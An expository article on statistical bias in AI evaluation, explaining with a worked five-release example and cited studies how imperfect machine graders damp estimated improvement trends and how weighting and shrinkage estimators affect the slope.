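# Bias in trends estimated from few human grades and many machine grades in AI evaluation

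## What is being estimated when people grade only some of the answers?

A program can check an AI system's answer when the task has a short answer. Proofs written in ordinary language, clinical advice and software patches are harder to check, because only a qualified person can say with much authority whether the work is good. Evaluators who want to track progress on such work across several generations of systems can rarely afford to have people grade every answer. Instead, people grade a small sample, a machine grades the rest, and the evaluator fits one line through the combined results. The slope of that line estimates how fast the systems are improving. This estimate can be systematically wrong, often too low, even when the machine agrees with the people on the great majority of answers.

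A *human grade* is a qualified person's verdict on one answer. A *learned grader* is a model that predicts the human grade, and its predictions are *machine grades*. The *labelled sample* is the set of answers that have both kinds of grade. The *trend* is the change in the true average grade per release or per unit of time, usually a fitted slope.

### Why people grade so few answers

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work produced by AI models with work produced by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The design called for nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The paper also plots the performance of OpenAI's models over time and finds a roughly linear rise. Adding one model to that trend requires the same amount of grading.

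Logistics and time limit human grading, as does money. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) attributes both the difficulty of large human evaluations and the common use of language models as judges in their place to the logistics of recruiting physicians. A developer who changes a system every few weeks also cannot wait for a panel to convene.

Machine grades cost very little by comparison. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid between $0.0016 and $0.162 per proof, depending on the grading model. At those prices, grading 5,000 answers would cost between $8 and $810. One expert spending an hour on each answer would need two and a half years of full-time work to grade the same 5,000.

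Human grades are noisy too. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The human grade is still the target, because evaluators would use human grades for every answer if they could afford to.

### What grades the rest

The most common substitute for a human grader is a general-purpose language model prompted with grading instructions and the answer. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built one for proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Their grader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. They built it because expert marking is too slow and expensive to scale, but they still used expert grades for all their primary results on proofs. Prompted models can also be expensive. The judge in *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI systems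 try to replicate research papers, checks each requirement of a long rubric separately and costs about $66 per submission, though an expert would cost far more.

Other evaluators train a grader on the task. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make comparisons the way their experts do. It matched a human verdict 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. They offer the model as a faster and cheaper proxy for human comparison, which they still recommend.

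A learned grader can also be a regression. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) use a large stock of machine ratings to learn a short list of numbers describing each system and each prompt. They then hold those numbers fixed and use a small set of human grades to fit an ordinal regression (a regression for ordered categories such as poor, fair and good) that predicts human grades from them. With human grades for as little as 10% of the data, the fitted model predicts the rest. It can also predict average scores for systems that no person has graded.

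Automatic tests are an older substitute for human grades. They are not strictly learned graders, because nobody fits them to human grades, but they serve the same purpose in estimating a trend. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches for real software issues by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge them. For its main analysis, METR showed the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and assumed they would have refused every failing patch, so the test result took the place of a human grade for those patches. A small check supported this assumption. Among 27 issues with failing patches, METR found one where the tests had rejected valid work.

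### Five releases with known pass rates

The true value of what is being estimated is rarely known in real data, so a hypothetical example is useful. Suppose a developer publishes five releases of a system, A to E, one period apart. Each release answers 1,000 questions, and each answer either passes or fails. The true pass rates are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80%, a slope of 15 percentage points per release. People grade 40 randomly chosen answers from each release, 200 in all. A single learned grader grades all 5,000 answers.

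| Release | True pass rate | Good answers out of 1,000 | Standard error of 40 human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 200 | 6.3 points |
| B | 35% | 350 | 7.5 points |
| C | 50% | 500 | 7.9 points |
| D | 65% | 650 | 7.5 points |
| E | 80% | 800 | 6.3 points |

The standard error is how far a random sample's estimate typically falls from the true value by chance alone. For a pass rate *p* and *n* graded answers, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 40 human grades, it is between 6 and 8 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce an estimate of 26% for release A.

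The learned grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. Both are 85% in the example, so the grader agrees with people on 85% of answers whatever the pass rate.

Grayzel ran three inexpensive models over 1,000 human-graded proofs, and their pass/fail grades matched the human ones 80 to 87% of the time. Their sensitivities were 81, 89 and 95%. Their specificities were about 90, 82 and 72% in the same order, calculated from the published precision figures and the 34% of proofs that the human graders had passed. The example's 85% is near the middle of these figures, though real graders tend to be better either at passing good proofs or at failing bad ones. Agreement alone would have been a poor guide, because a rule that failed every proof would have agreed with the human graders on 66% of this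 set despite having zero sensitivity.

### Level, difference and trend

An evaluator may want to estimate the *level* of one system (the share of C's answers that are good), the *difference* between two systems (how much better D is than C), or the *trend* across many systems. The same grades can be used to estimate all three, but grades that are good enough for one may not be good enough for the others.

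A lenient grader shows why they will not. Suppose it scored every release exactly 6 points too high, at 26, 41, 56, 71 and 86%. Every level would be wrong, while every difference would still be right, and so would the slope. The algebra is short. With five equally spaced releases, the least-squares slope is

(−2A − B + D + 2E) / 10,

where the letters stand for the measured pass rates. The weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 add up to zero, so any amount added to all five rates drops out. An evaluator could use this grader for years, be wrong about every single release, and report the pace of improvement perfectly.

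A grader with constant error rates can still misstate the pass rate by a different amount for each release. The grader with 85% sensitivity and specificity passes, on average, 170 of release A's 200 good answers and 120 of its 800 bad ones, so A appears at 29%, nine points too high. Release C appears at 50%, which is correct because the wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers balance. Release E appears at 71%, nine points too low. The error therefore shifts by 18 points between A and E even though the grader has not changed, and the slope through these expected rates is 10.5 points per release instead of the true 15.

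*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a grader's errors bias the score of a single system. In its example, the grader wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. The raw score is therefore too high for any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any system above that. An evaluator who validated this grader on a system near 75% would find almost no bias in the average and might wrongly conclude that the grader was safe to use on the whole series.

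An estimated difference between two systems depends on how the grader treats each one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that comparing systems is less reliable than measuring one, because a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit another's. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The clinical evaluation found a milder version of this problem. Its machine judges generally picked the same best model as the physicians but differed significantly on the other ranks, which also matter for estimating a trend.

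The same data can give much stronger evidence about a level than about a trend, as METR's patches show. METR scaled both the maintainers' merge rate and the test-based score by how well human-written patches did on each, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that the projects had in fact merged. On that scale, the merge rate was about 24 points below the test-based score, with a standard error of 2.7, which is very strong evidence about the level. The test-based score also rose faster, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error on this figure was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been state of the art at release, the gap in level was still about 21 points, while the gap in trend fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the result on trend weak evidence, and that seems right.

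### Three simple estimates and their errors

Repeating the exercise many times, with a new random draw of answers for the human graders and new chance errors by the machine, would produce different estimates. *Bias* is the difference between their average and the truth. *Variance* measures how widely they scatter around that average, and its square root is the standard error. *Mean squared error* is the average squared difference between the estimates and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the variance but does not change the bias.

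The simplest estimate is the average of the human grades alone. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining expensive scores with cheap ones, starts from this average. The estimate is unbiased because people grade a random sample, but it can be noisy. The measured difference between releases A and B has a standard error of almost 10 points against a true difference of 15, and roughly one sample in twenty would put A ahead of B. The slope is more precise because it pools all 200 grades. Its standard error is 2.1 points per release, so most samples would give a slope between 11 and 19. That is precise enough to tell improvement from stagnation, but not to tell whether progress had sped up by a fifth.

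With machine grades alone, 1,000 answers per release bring the sampling error below 2 points, but any bias remains. At release A the mean squared error is about 83 (a bias of 9, squared, plus a variance of about 2), against 40 for the human grades. At release C, where the bias is zero, it is under 3, against 62 for the human grades. So the same grader is worse than 40 human grades at one release and far better at another. Correcting for bias can also increase the total error. Fiedler cites an older result from epidemiology in which an estimate corrected for a test's errors had a higher mean squared error than the raw figure, because the correction added more variance than the squared bias it removed.

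In practice, estimates commonly rely on machine grades alone, usually with a small human-graded sample to check the machine. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, most of the reported numbers come from an automatic grader. Human experts graded one full run for each of two models and found high consistency with the automatic scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes how researchers commonly check a judge against a few human scores, report "substantial agreement", and then run their statistics on the machine scores as though people had produced them. In Arawjo's simulations, this inflates the rate of false findings, and for many agreement measures the risk is highest where agreement looks almost perfect. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that the human grades are used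 only to validate the machine and are then left out of the result. Kim also cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions (1 is perfect), a variation that a single overall figure would have hidden.

The last of the simple estimates uses the human grade where one exists and the machine grade everywhere else. METR's main analysis has this form, with test failures in place of machine grades. Filling in predictions for missing grades is valid only if the predictions are right on average, as Kim notes. If they aren't, a few human grades do very little to correct the overall estimate. In the example, people have graded 4% of the answers, which lowers the expected figure for release A from 29% to 28.6%, when the truth is 20%. Even if people graded 400 of the 1,000 answers instead of 40, the figure for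 A would still be more than 5 points too high. The human grades can help much more if the evaluator uses them to estimate the machine's error, instead of only replacing individual machine grades.

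## Why does an imperfect grader flatten a trend?

A machine pass can come from a good answer that the grader passes correctly or from a bad one that it passes by mistake. If a share *p* of a release's answers is truly good, the expected machine pass rate is therefore

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in *p* turns this into a straight line:

expected machine pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*.

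Lee and colleagues base their analysis of language-model judges on the same equation. The term 1 − specificity is the pass rate that the grader would give a system with no good answers. It is the same for every release, so it affects the levels but not the trend. The multiplier of *p*, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is the *damping factor*, which is the expected estimated slope divided by the true slope. A factor of 1 leaves the slope unchanged. A factor between 0 and 1 systematically shrinks the estimated trend towards zero, which is called *damping*.

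Suppose a new release replaces 100 bad answers with 100 good ones. The grader in the running example, with sensitivity and specificity of 85%, passes 85 of the good ones. But it had already passed 15 of the bad ones, so its count of passing answers rises by only 70. This ratio of 70 to 100 is the damping factor, 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.7.

| Release | True pass rate | Expected machine pass rate | Error |
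|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| B | 35% | 39.5% | +4.5 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 65% | 60.5% | −4.5 points |
| E | 80% | 71% | −9 points |

The factor of 0.7 reduces the slope in the machine grades from 15 points per release to 10.5. Every other difference within the series shrinks in the same proportion, so if progress had sped up halfway through, the measured speed-up would be 70% of the real one. Even a system whose answers were all good would score only 85%.

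Sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 2, so the factor cannot exceed 1. A trend in pass rates can therefore look too steep only if the grader's error rates change from one release to the next. A grader that passes good and bad answers equally often has a factor of zero and produces a flat line however fast the systems improve.

### Agreement and average error do not reveal the damping

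When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the damping factor is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 95% reduces the slope by a tenth, 90% by a fifth, and 75% by half. When sensitivity and specificity differ, the agreement rate only roughly indicates the damping factor. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) plots seven classifiers that are all 90% accurate. Their damping factors, calculated from the published error rates, range from 0.72 to 0.86.

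Graders with very different habits can also flatten a trend almost equally. The three inexpensive proof graders that Grayzel tested ranged from strict to lenient, yet their factors are about 0.71, 0.71 and 0.67. If those error rates held across a whole series, the strict grader's scores would be too low for any system with more than about 34% good proofs, and the lenient grader's would be too high for any system with fewer than about 85%. The two sets of scores would differ widely in level, but both would understate the pace of improvement by about 30%.

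Checking the average error does not help either, because the errors for the five releases in the table add up to zero. Of the 200 answers in the labelled sample, people would pass 100 on average. The machine would pass 85 of those and 15 of the other 100, which is also 100 in total. An evaluator who pooled the sample would correctly find no average bias, but might then trust a slope that is 30% too low. Checking the agreement rate for each release would not reveal the problem, since it is 85% throughout.

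The average gap is exactly zero in this example only because the average true pass rate happens to equal the one rate that this grader measures correctly. If the true pass rate had averaged 70% instead, the machine's average would be 64%, and a pooled check with enough human grades would reveal the 6-point gap. But adding 6 points to every release's machine pass rate would still leave the slope at 70% of the true slope.

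### The problem before AI graders

Epidemiologists dealt with this problem long before AI evaluation, because errors in a screening test also distort estimates of how common a disease is. González and colleagues trace the usual adjustment to papers from 1966 and 1970.

In machine learning, Forman (2005) studied this problem in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*. He wanted to follow quantities such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month, which requires an accurate count but not an accurate verdict on each article. The obvious method is to train a classifier and count the articles it marks as positive. Forman tested this method on 21 text-sorting tasks, varying the share of positives in the test set from 5 to 95%, and found that the counts were consistently biased. In one example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives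 gave counts that were too high when positives were rare and too low when they were common, although it scored nearly 90% in ordinary validation. More training data did not remove the bias. Forman explained that researchers had overlooked it because they usually test a classifier on data with the same share of positives as the training data, which hides the effect. Validating a grader on a single release can hide the bias in the same way.

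*Quantifying trends accurately despite classifier error and class imbalance* (Forman, 2006) addresses trends directly, including cases where one class is much rarer than the other. Rare positives make the damping worse because, as González and colleagues explain, a classifier trained on few positives tends to call almost everything negative, which lowers its sensitivity. The same could happen to a grader trained on the work of early, weak systems, because it would have seen few good answers. One of Forman's remedies was to choose the pass threshold that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This difference equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the same threshold also gives the least damping.

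*Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (Forman, 2008), which opens with the example of the monthly prevalence of influenza, states the result as a theorem. An imperfect classifier counts correctly at one particular share of positives, overestimates below it and underestimates above it. When the true share moves away from that point, the count moves by the same amount multiplied by the damping factor. The proof assumes that positives keep looking like the earlier positives, and negatives like the earlier negatives. Forman's 2005 paper had already excluded the case where the character of a class changes over time. That case is hard to exclude for AI systems, since a new release often writes differently as well as better.

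### Graders that give probabilities

Many graders give each answer a probability or a score, and the evaluator averages these instead of counting passes. If good answers score *a* on average and bad answers score *b*, a release with a share *p* of good answers averages *b* + (*a* − *b*) × *p*, so the damping factor is *a* − *b*. For a grader that can only give 1 or 0, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is 1 − specificity.

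Even a *calibrated* grader can have this problem. A grader is calibrated if people pass 70% of the answers to which it gives 70%, and likewise for every other value. Its average prediction then matches the true pass rate on the data used for calibration, but may not match it on later data. Forman called the idea of adding up calibrated probabilities ill-conceived, because the calibration no longer holds when the mix of good and bad answers changes.

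Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, worked out how much of the change goes missing. Tasche's application was forecasting the rate at which borrowers default, but the result covers any yes-or-no outcome. Let *S* be the grader's calibrated probability for an answer, and let π be the share of good answers in the calibration data. Because an answer with score *S* is good with probability *S*, the means are

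mean score of good answers = average of *S*² / π

mean score of bad answers = (π − average of *S*²) / (1 − π).

Subtracting one from the other and simplifying leaves

gap = variance of *S* / (π(1 − π)).

The denominator is the variance of the pass/fail grade itself. The ratio is therefore *R*², the share of the variation in human grades that the predictions account for. If good answers look the same in every period, and so do bad ones, the average prediction in a later period is

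(1 − *R*²) × old pass rate + *R*² × new pass rate.

Suppose half of the answers in the calibration data are good. The grader scores half of all the answers at 18% and the other half at 82%, and these scores are calibrated, so 18% of the first group and 82% of the second are good. The grader's *R*² is about 0.4, and its average score is about 70% for good answers and 30% for bad ones. If the true pass rate rises from 50% to 80% and these two averages stay the same, the average prediction rises from 50% to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, a gain of 12 points instead of 30.

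The scores are no longer calibrated at that point, because the grader still gives scores that were accurate when good answers were less common. When 80% of all answers are good, an answer that scores 82% is good about 95% of the time, and one that scores 18% is good almost half the time.

Calibrating a pass/fail grader can make the damping worse. In the running example, an evaluator might replace every machine pass with 85% and every machine fail with 15%, the correct probabilities for the labelled sample as a whole. These calibrated scores are better estimates, on average over the sample, of whether each answer is good. But good answers would then score 74.5% on average and bad ones 25.5%, which would lower the damping factor from 0.7 to 0.49 and the estimated slope from 10.5 points per release to about 7.4.

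### Two ways for answers to improve

The damping by *R*² depends on how the answers change as the systems get better. Tasche's formula assumes *label shift*, also known as prior probability shift, in which the proportions of good and bad answers change but the good answers look the same as before, as a group, and so do the bad ones. A developer could produce something close to this by generating proofs with one fixed model and adding, at each release, a formal checker that discards more of the faulty proofs, whatever they look like. Sound proofs would look the same in every release but make up a growing share of the total, and a grader that could only partly tell sound proofs from faulty ones would miss part of that gain.

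Under *covariate shift*, the answers' features change over time, but an answer with given features has the same chance of passing in every period. Suppose a medical assistant's answers either ask about the patient's current medication or don't, and in every release physicians pass 82% of those that ask and 18% of those that don't. If half of the answers ask in an early release and 97% do in a later one, the physicians' pass rate rises from 50 to 80%. A grader that scores each answer 82 or 18% based only on this feature has an average score that also rises from 50 to 80%. These are the same scores as before, with the same *R*² of about 0.4 in the early release, but here the trend is not damped.

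New human grades are needed to tell which of the two conditions holds, because the average machine grade is consistent with both. If the calibrated grader's average rises from 50% to 62%, the true pass rate is 62% under covariate shift and 80% under label shift.

A serious argument treats human grading as a case of covariate shift. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, distinguish labels that exist before a text from labels that people assign after reading it. An author's identity shapes the text, so it makes sense to assume label shift, in which each author's style stays fixed while the mix of authors changes. An annotator's verdict is a response to the text, which fits covariate shift, because a trained annotator who applies the same standard should give the same text the same label in any year. Card and Smith object that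 nearly all earlier work on estimating proportions assumed label shift, which they think does not fit most projects that rely on human annotation. Verdicts on AI answers are also responses to a text, so their argument would seem to imply that a well-calibrated grader does not flatten a trend.

The chance that a person would pass an answer, given the grader's score, stays constant over time only if the grader uses enough of the information people use. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls this kind of constancy fragile, because it can hold for a detailed description of each case and fail once the description is simplified. For example, an expert may fail a proof because of one unjustified step, while an AI grader that responds mainly to structure and fluency gives the same score to a sound proof and a faulty one. The expert's verdict on a given text stays constant from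 year to year, as Card and Smith require. But as the systems improve, more of the proofs with that score are sound, so a proof with that score becomes more likely to pass.

Card and Smith note that a model can be perfectly calibrated on its labelled sample by giving every document the same probability, the overall share of positives. If that share were 50%, the model would report 50% for every release when used as a grader. Its calibration would not prevent this, because it uses none of the information in the answers. By contrast, a grader that predicted every human verdict perfectly would have an *R*² of 1, and both conditions would give the same undamped trend.

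Which condition fits better probably depends on the task. Label shift seems to fit better where a single hidden fault can make an answer wrong even though it looks fine, as with proofs and many software patches. Covariate shift is more plausible where people judge mostly by features that a grader can also detect, such as whether a medical answer covers the necessary points. Most real series probably mix the two. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's behaviour, given the true label, stays the same while accuracy changes, and they justify this by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. That is a weak reason on its own, since an unchanged judge can still make different mistakes on different systems' answers. They acknowledge that length and style may affect its verdicts.

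### Which kinds of noise flatten a slope?

Random errors in machine grades average out when they are unrelated to the true grade. If a grader added a random amount to every score, and that amount averaged zero for good and bad answers alike, the estimated slope would be less precise but correct on average.

Mistakes on a pass/fail grade cannot behave like that, because a mistake on a good answer always lowers the machine's count of passes and a mistake on a bad answer always raises it. Even if the grader's mistakes in the running example fell on answers entirely at random, most of those on release A would be wrongly passed answers, because most of A's answers are bad. On release E, where most answers are good, most mistakes would be wrongly failed answers. The net effect of random mistakes therefore depends on the true pass rate. They raise the measured pass rate for A and lower it for E,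 which flattens the line.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, separate these kinds of error in a very different setting. They study wealth maps of Africa, in which a model predicts the wealth of each place from satellite images. Other researchers can then use the map to estimate whether aid projects made people better off. Pettersson and colleagues write each prediction as

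prediction = *k* × true wealth + *m* + *e*,

where *m* is a constant error, *e* is noise that averages zero, and *k* is at most 1. They then compare places that received a project with places that did not. The constant *m* cancels out in the comparison, *e* averages out, and the estimated effect is *k* times the true one. Replacing the two groups of places with two releases of an AI system gives the damping formula again.

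Their data also offer a rough check on the version of the *R*² result for continuous outcomes. If a regression's predictions are calibrated, a one-point difference in the true value should produce an average difference of *R*² points in the prediction. The full dataset has about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 countries. The models overestimated wealth in poor places and underestimated it in rich ones. The average slope was 0.79, close to the models' *R*² of 0.74 to 0.76 on held-out data.

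Pettersson and colleagues explain the flattening as hedging. If a model is trained on thousands of places with a wealth index near 70 and only one near 80, the prediction that minimises its expected error for a place that looks like an 80 will be nearer to 70. For the same reason, a grader fitted to human scores tends to pull the scores of unusual answers towards the average. When they simulated aid projects with known effects, the uncorrected predictions recovered only a little over half of the true effect (a slope of 0.535). That figure is specific to their simulation and should not be applied to AI graders, but it shows that the loss can be large.

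They also tried an existing training method that penalises a model for being too high or too low in any fifth of the wealth distribution. On the satellite data, it raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered *R*² to between 0.67 and 0.70. The model that predicted individual places more accurately was therefore worse at preserving the differences between them. An evaluator who chooses a grader only by its accuracy on single answers may unknowingly pick one that has the same problem. The training method doesn't reliably fix this, since it recovered only 64% of the effect in the simulations.

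Noise in the horizontal variable flattens a slope even when it is completely random. Random errors in the recorded positions spread the points out sideways without changing their heights, so the same rise is stretched over a longer distance. For a fitted straight line with many points, the slope shrinks by the factor

variance of true positions / (variance of true positions + variance of the errors).

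The five releases in the running example sit at positions −2 to 2, which have a variance of 2. If a long series had the same spread and its dates were typically off by one period (an error variance of 1), the factor would be 2/3, and a true slope of 15 would be estimated at about 10. Release dates are normally public, so this rarely affects trends over time.

The length of a task is much harder to know. METR measures it by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which METR estimates by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against task length. In METR's January 2026 update, the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also revised its estimates of human time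 for 26 tasks in the same update.

If the estimates scatter randomly around the true lengths, the fitted curve will be too flat, so success will seem to fall more gently with task length than it does. In a simplified version with a straight line, this makes the trend in time horizons across models too steep. The flattened line still passes through the average task length and the average success rate, so its 50% point moves further from the average length. Weak models then get horizons that are too short, and strong models get horizons that are too long. METR's actual curve is not a straight line, and the estimated times are concentrated among the longest tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and its direction is somewhat uncertain too. The flattening mostly disappears if the true lengths instead scatter around the estimates, as they would if each estimate were an unbiased best guess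 from the task's description.

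## What does weighting human and machine grades by their errors do to the trend?

The evaluator in the running example has two estimates of each release's pass rate. The mean of 40 human grades is unbiased but noisy, and the mean of 1,000 machine grades is precise but biased toward 50%. A common way to use both is a *composite estimate*, a weighted average that gives the more accurate estimate more weight.

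If the human estimate has the same weight *w* in every release, and the true pass rate is *p*, the expected composite is

*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (constant + *d* × *p*),

where *d* is the grader's own damping factor. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the damping factor of the composite:

*w* + (1 − *w*)*d*.

With *d* = 0.7, equal weights give a factor of 0.85, so the slope is about 12.8 points per release instead of 15. A factor of 0.95 would require a human weight of 83%. Using the human grade where one exists and the machine grade everywhere else is also a composite. Its *w* is the share of answers that people graded, 4%, so its factor is only 0.712.

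### Three ways to choose the weights

The textbook method makes each weight inversely proportional to the estimate's sampling variance. This gives the most precise combination if the errors of the two estimates are independent, as they nearly are here. At release A, the variance is 40 for the human grades and about 2 for the machine grades, so the human grades get 2/(2 + 40), or about 5%, of the weight. The slope through the five composites is 10.7.

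Adding more machine grades makes the bias worse. With 100,000 per release, the weight on human grades would fall almost to zero and the slope would fall to 10.5. Doubling the human grades to 80 per release would raise the slope only to 10.9. The original estimate also looks very reliable because its standard error is about 0.45. The evaluator might therefore report a 95% interval of roughly 9.8 to 11.6, when the true slope is 15.

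Variance weighting fails because it ignores bias. Suppose the evaluator somehow knew the machine grader's bias at every release and weighted by mean squared error instead of variance. At release A, the mean squared error is 83 for the machine grades and 40 for the human grades, so the human grades get 83/(83 + 40), or about 67%, of the weight.

| Release | True pass rate | Human weight, by variance | Expected composite | Human weight, by squared error | Expected composite |
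|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 28.6% | 67% | 22.9% |
| B | 35% | 4% | 39.3% | 28% | 38.2% |
| C | 50% | 4% | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| D | 65% | 4% | 60.7% | 28% | 61.8% |
| E | 80% | 5% | 71.4% | 67% | 77.1% |
| Slope | 15 | | 10.7 | | 13.2 |

The slope improves to 13.2, but the line is no longer straight. The composite rises by 15.3 points from A to B and by only 11.8 from B to C, so steady progress appears to slow down in the middle of the series and then speed up. The composite keeps most of the machine's bias at B, where that bias (4.5 points) is smaller than the human grades' standard error (7.5 points), but removes most of it at A, where the bias is larger than the human error.

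An evaluator who knew the bias at each release would subtract it and not need to weight by it. More realistically, an evaluator would estimate one bias for the grader from all 200 labelled answers. As the previous section showed, the errors cancel across the five releases, so this estimate is zero on average. The machine's mean squared error then appears to equal its variance, so the method becomes variance weighting and gives a slope of 10.7. In any one sample, chance alone would typically produce an apparent bias of 2 or 3 points, but using 2.7 would raise the slope only to about 11.3.

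Pooling the releases can be reasonable. Maia Polo and colleagues also use one small set of human grades for all systems, but their regression has several parameters, so it can stretch a compressed scale as well as shift it, while a correction for a single average bias can only shift it. Their method still depends on the same regression being right for every system.

### Estimating the weights from the same few grades

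The evaluator could instead estimate the bias separately for each release by comparing the human and machine grades on that release's 40 labelled answers. Each estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points. At release C, where the true bias is zero, the squared estimate would average 37.5. Using 37.5 as the squared bias would give the human grades about 39% of the weight instead of 4%.

The weights also depend on chance error in the human sample, which adds a new bias. Suppose the evaluator estimates the machine's bias at release A as the gap between the two averages, and the machine average is 29%. If the human sample gives 26%, the gap is small, the human weight is about 22%, and the composite is 28.4%. If the sample gives 14%, the human weight is 85% and the composite is 16.3%. The two samples miss the true 20% by the same amount in opposite directions, but the composites average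 22.3% because the machine average gets more weight when the human sample errs toward it.

Very weak or very strong systems cause a different problem. If only 2% of a release's answers are good, about 45% of samples of 40 contain no good answers. The usual formula then estimates the variance as zero, and the human grades get all the weight.

Survey statisticians have the same trouble. *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances* (2015) points out that a standard model treats sampling variances as known when in practice they are estimates, which adds substantial error. Its remedy is to pull the noisy variances towards one another as well as the means. Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimate the variances and covariances they need from a small preliminary sample or an older labelled dataset, so the weights need not depend on luck in the main sample. (Their method builds on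 prediction-powered inference, whose tuning weight works differently from *w*: it multiplies a difference that averages zero, so changing it affects the variance but not the bias.)

### Borrowing from the other releases

A composite combines two estimates of the same release. *Shrinkage* pulls each noisy estimate towards a common value or a statistical model's prediction, which usually draws on the other releases. Survey statisticians developed much of the theory of shrinkage for "small areas", such as counties where a national survey reached only a few people. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, trace it from a 1956 result by Charles Stein to the 1979 model of Fay and Herriot, now one of the standard tools.

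The Fay-Herriot model has two layers. A direct estimate, such as the average of 40 human grades, equals the true value plus sampling noise with variance *V*. The true value equals a regression prediction plus a real deviation with variance λ. The resulting estimate is

prediction + λ/(λ + *V*) × (direct estimate − prediction).

A noisier direct estimate therefore moves further towards the prediction. The method is *empirical Bayes* when the statistician estimates λ and the regression from the data instead of assuming them. Its effect on a trend depends almost entirely on the prediction.

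Early small-area methods shrank every estimate towards the overall average. In the running example, the true pass rates vary around their mean of 50% with a variance of 450, and the human estimates have an average sampling variance of about 51. If every release gets the same weight, each estimate keeps 450/(450 + 51), or about 90%, of its distance from the mean, and the slope falls from 15 to 13.5. With 10 human grades per release, it would fall to 10.3. Shrinking human estimates towards a common mean can therefore flatten the trend even without machine grades.

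Shrinking towards a straight line fitted through the human estimates avoids this. For equal variances, Datta and Ghosh's formula takes a weighted average of the direct estimates and the line's predictions. Refitting a line to the result gives exactly the same slope, because both parts have that slope. The method also shrinks deviations from the line, including any real speed-up or slowdown. The benefit is modest for a short series. With five releases, their error formula implies that the total squared error falls by at most a fifth.

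The evaluator can also use the machine's estimate as the prediction, in two ways. If the evaluator shrinks the human estimate directly towards the machine's pass rate, the grader's damping carries over, and the factor is again *w* + (1 − *w*)*d* for a constant weight. If the evaluator instead regresses the human estimates on the machine's pass rates, the regression can estimate that a one-point change in the machine's pass rate corresponds to a change of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, points in the human one. A machine pass rate of 29% then predicts a true rate of 20%. The regression removes almost all of the damping if the grader's error rates are the same for every release, but it has to estimate the 1.43 from only five noisy human averages.

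Smoothing over time shrinks each release towards its neighbours. In the example, a three-release moving average leaves B, C and D unchanged, since each is already midway between its neighbours. But averaging A with B alone, and E with D alone, moves A to 27.5% and E to 72.5%, and the slope drops to 12. Fitting a short line within each window instead of averaging would leave a straight trend intact.

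### Accurate points and an inaccurate slope

Li and Ignatiadis (2025) present a modern version of shrinkage towards the machine in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*. For each average they estimate, they use the labelled sample to remove the machine's bias, then shrink the corrected estimate back towards the machine's uncorrected average. The corrected estimate has weight ω/(ω + its variance). They use the same ω for every average and choose it to minimise an estimate of the total squared error.

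The method was tested on average star ratings for 200 food products, with 20% of the reviews labelled. With a language model fine-tuned on reviews of other products, the extra shrinkage towards the machine's average reduced the mean squared error by about 48%, while shrinking towards the overall average barely helped. With the same model before fine-tuning, the reductions were about 20% for the machine's average and 13% for the overall average. In a test on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups, they were about 13% and 5%. The machine's average was the better target in all three tests, and the method used it less when the predictions were poor.

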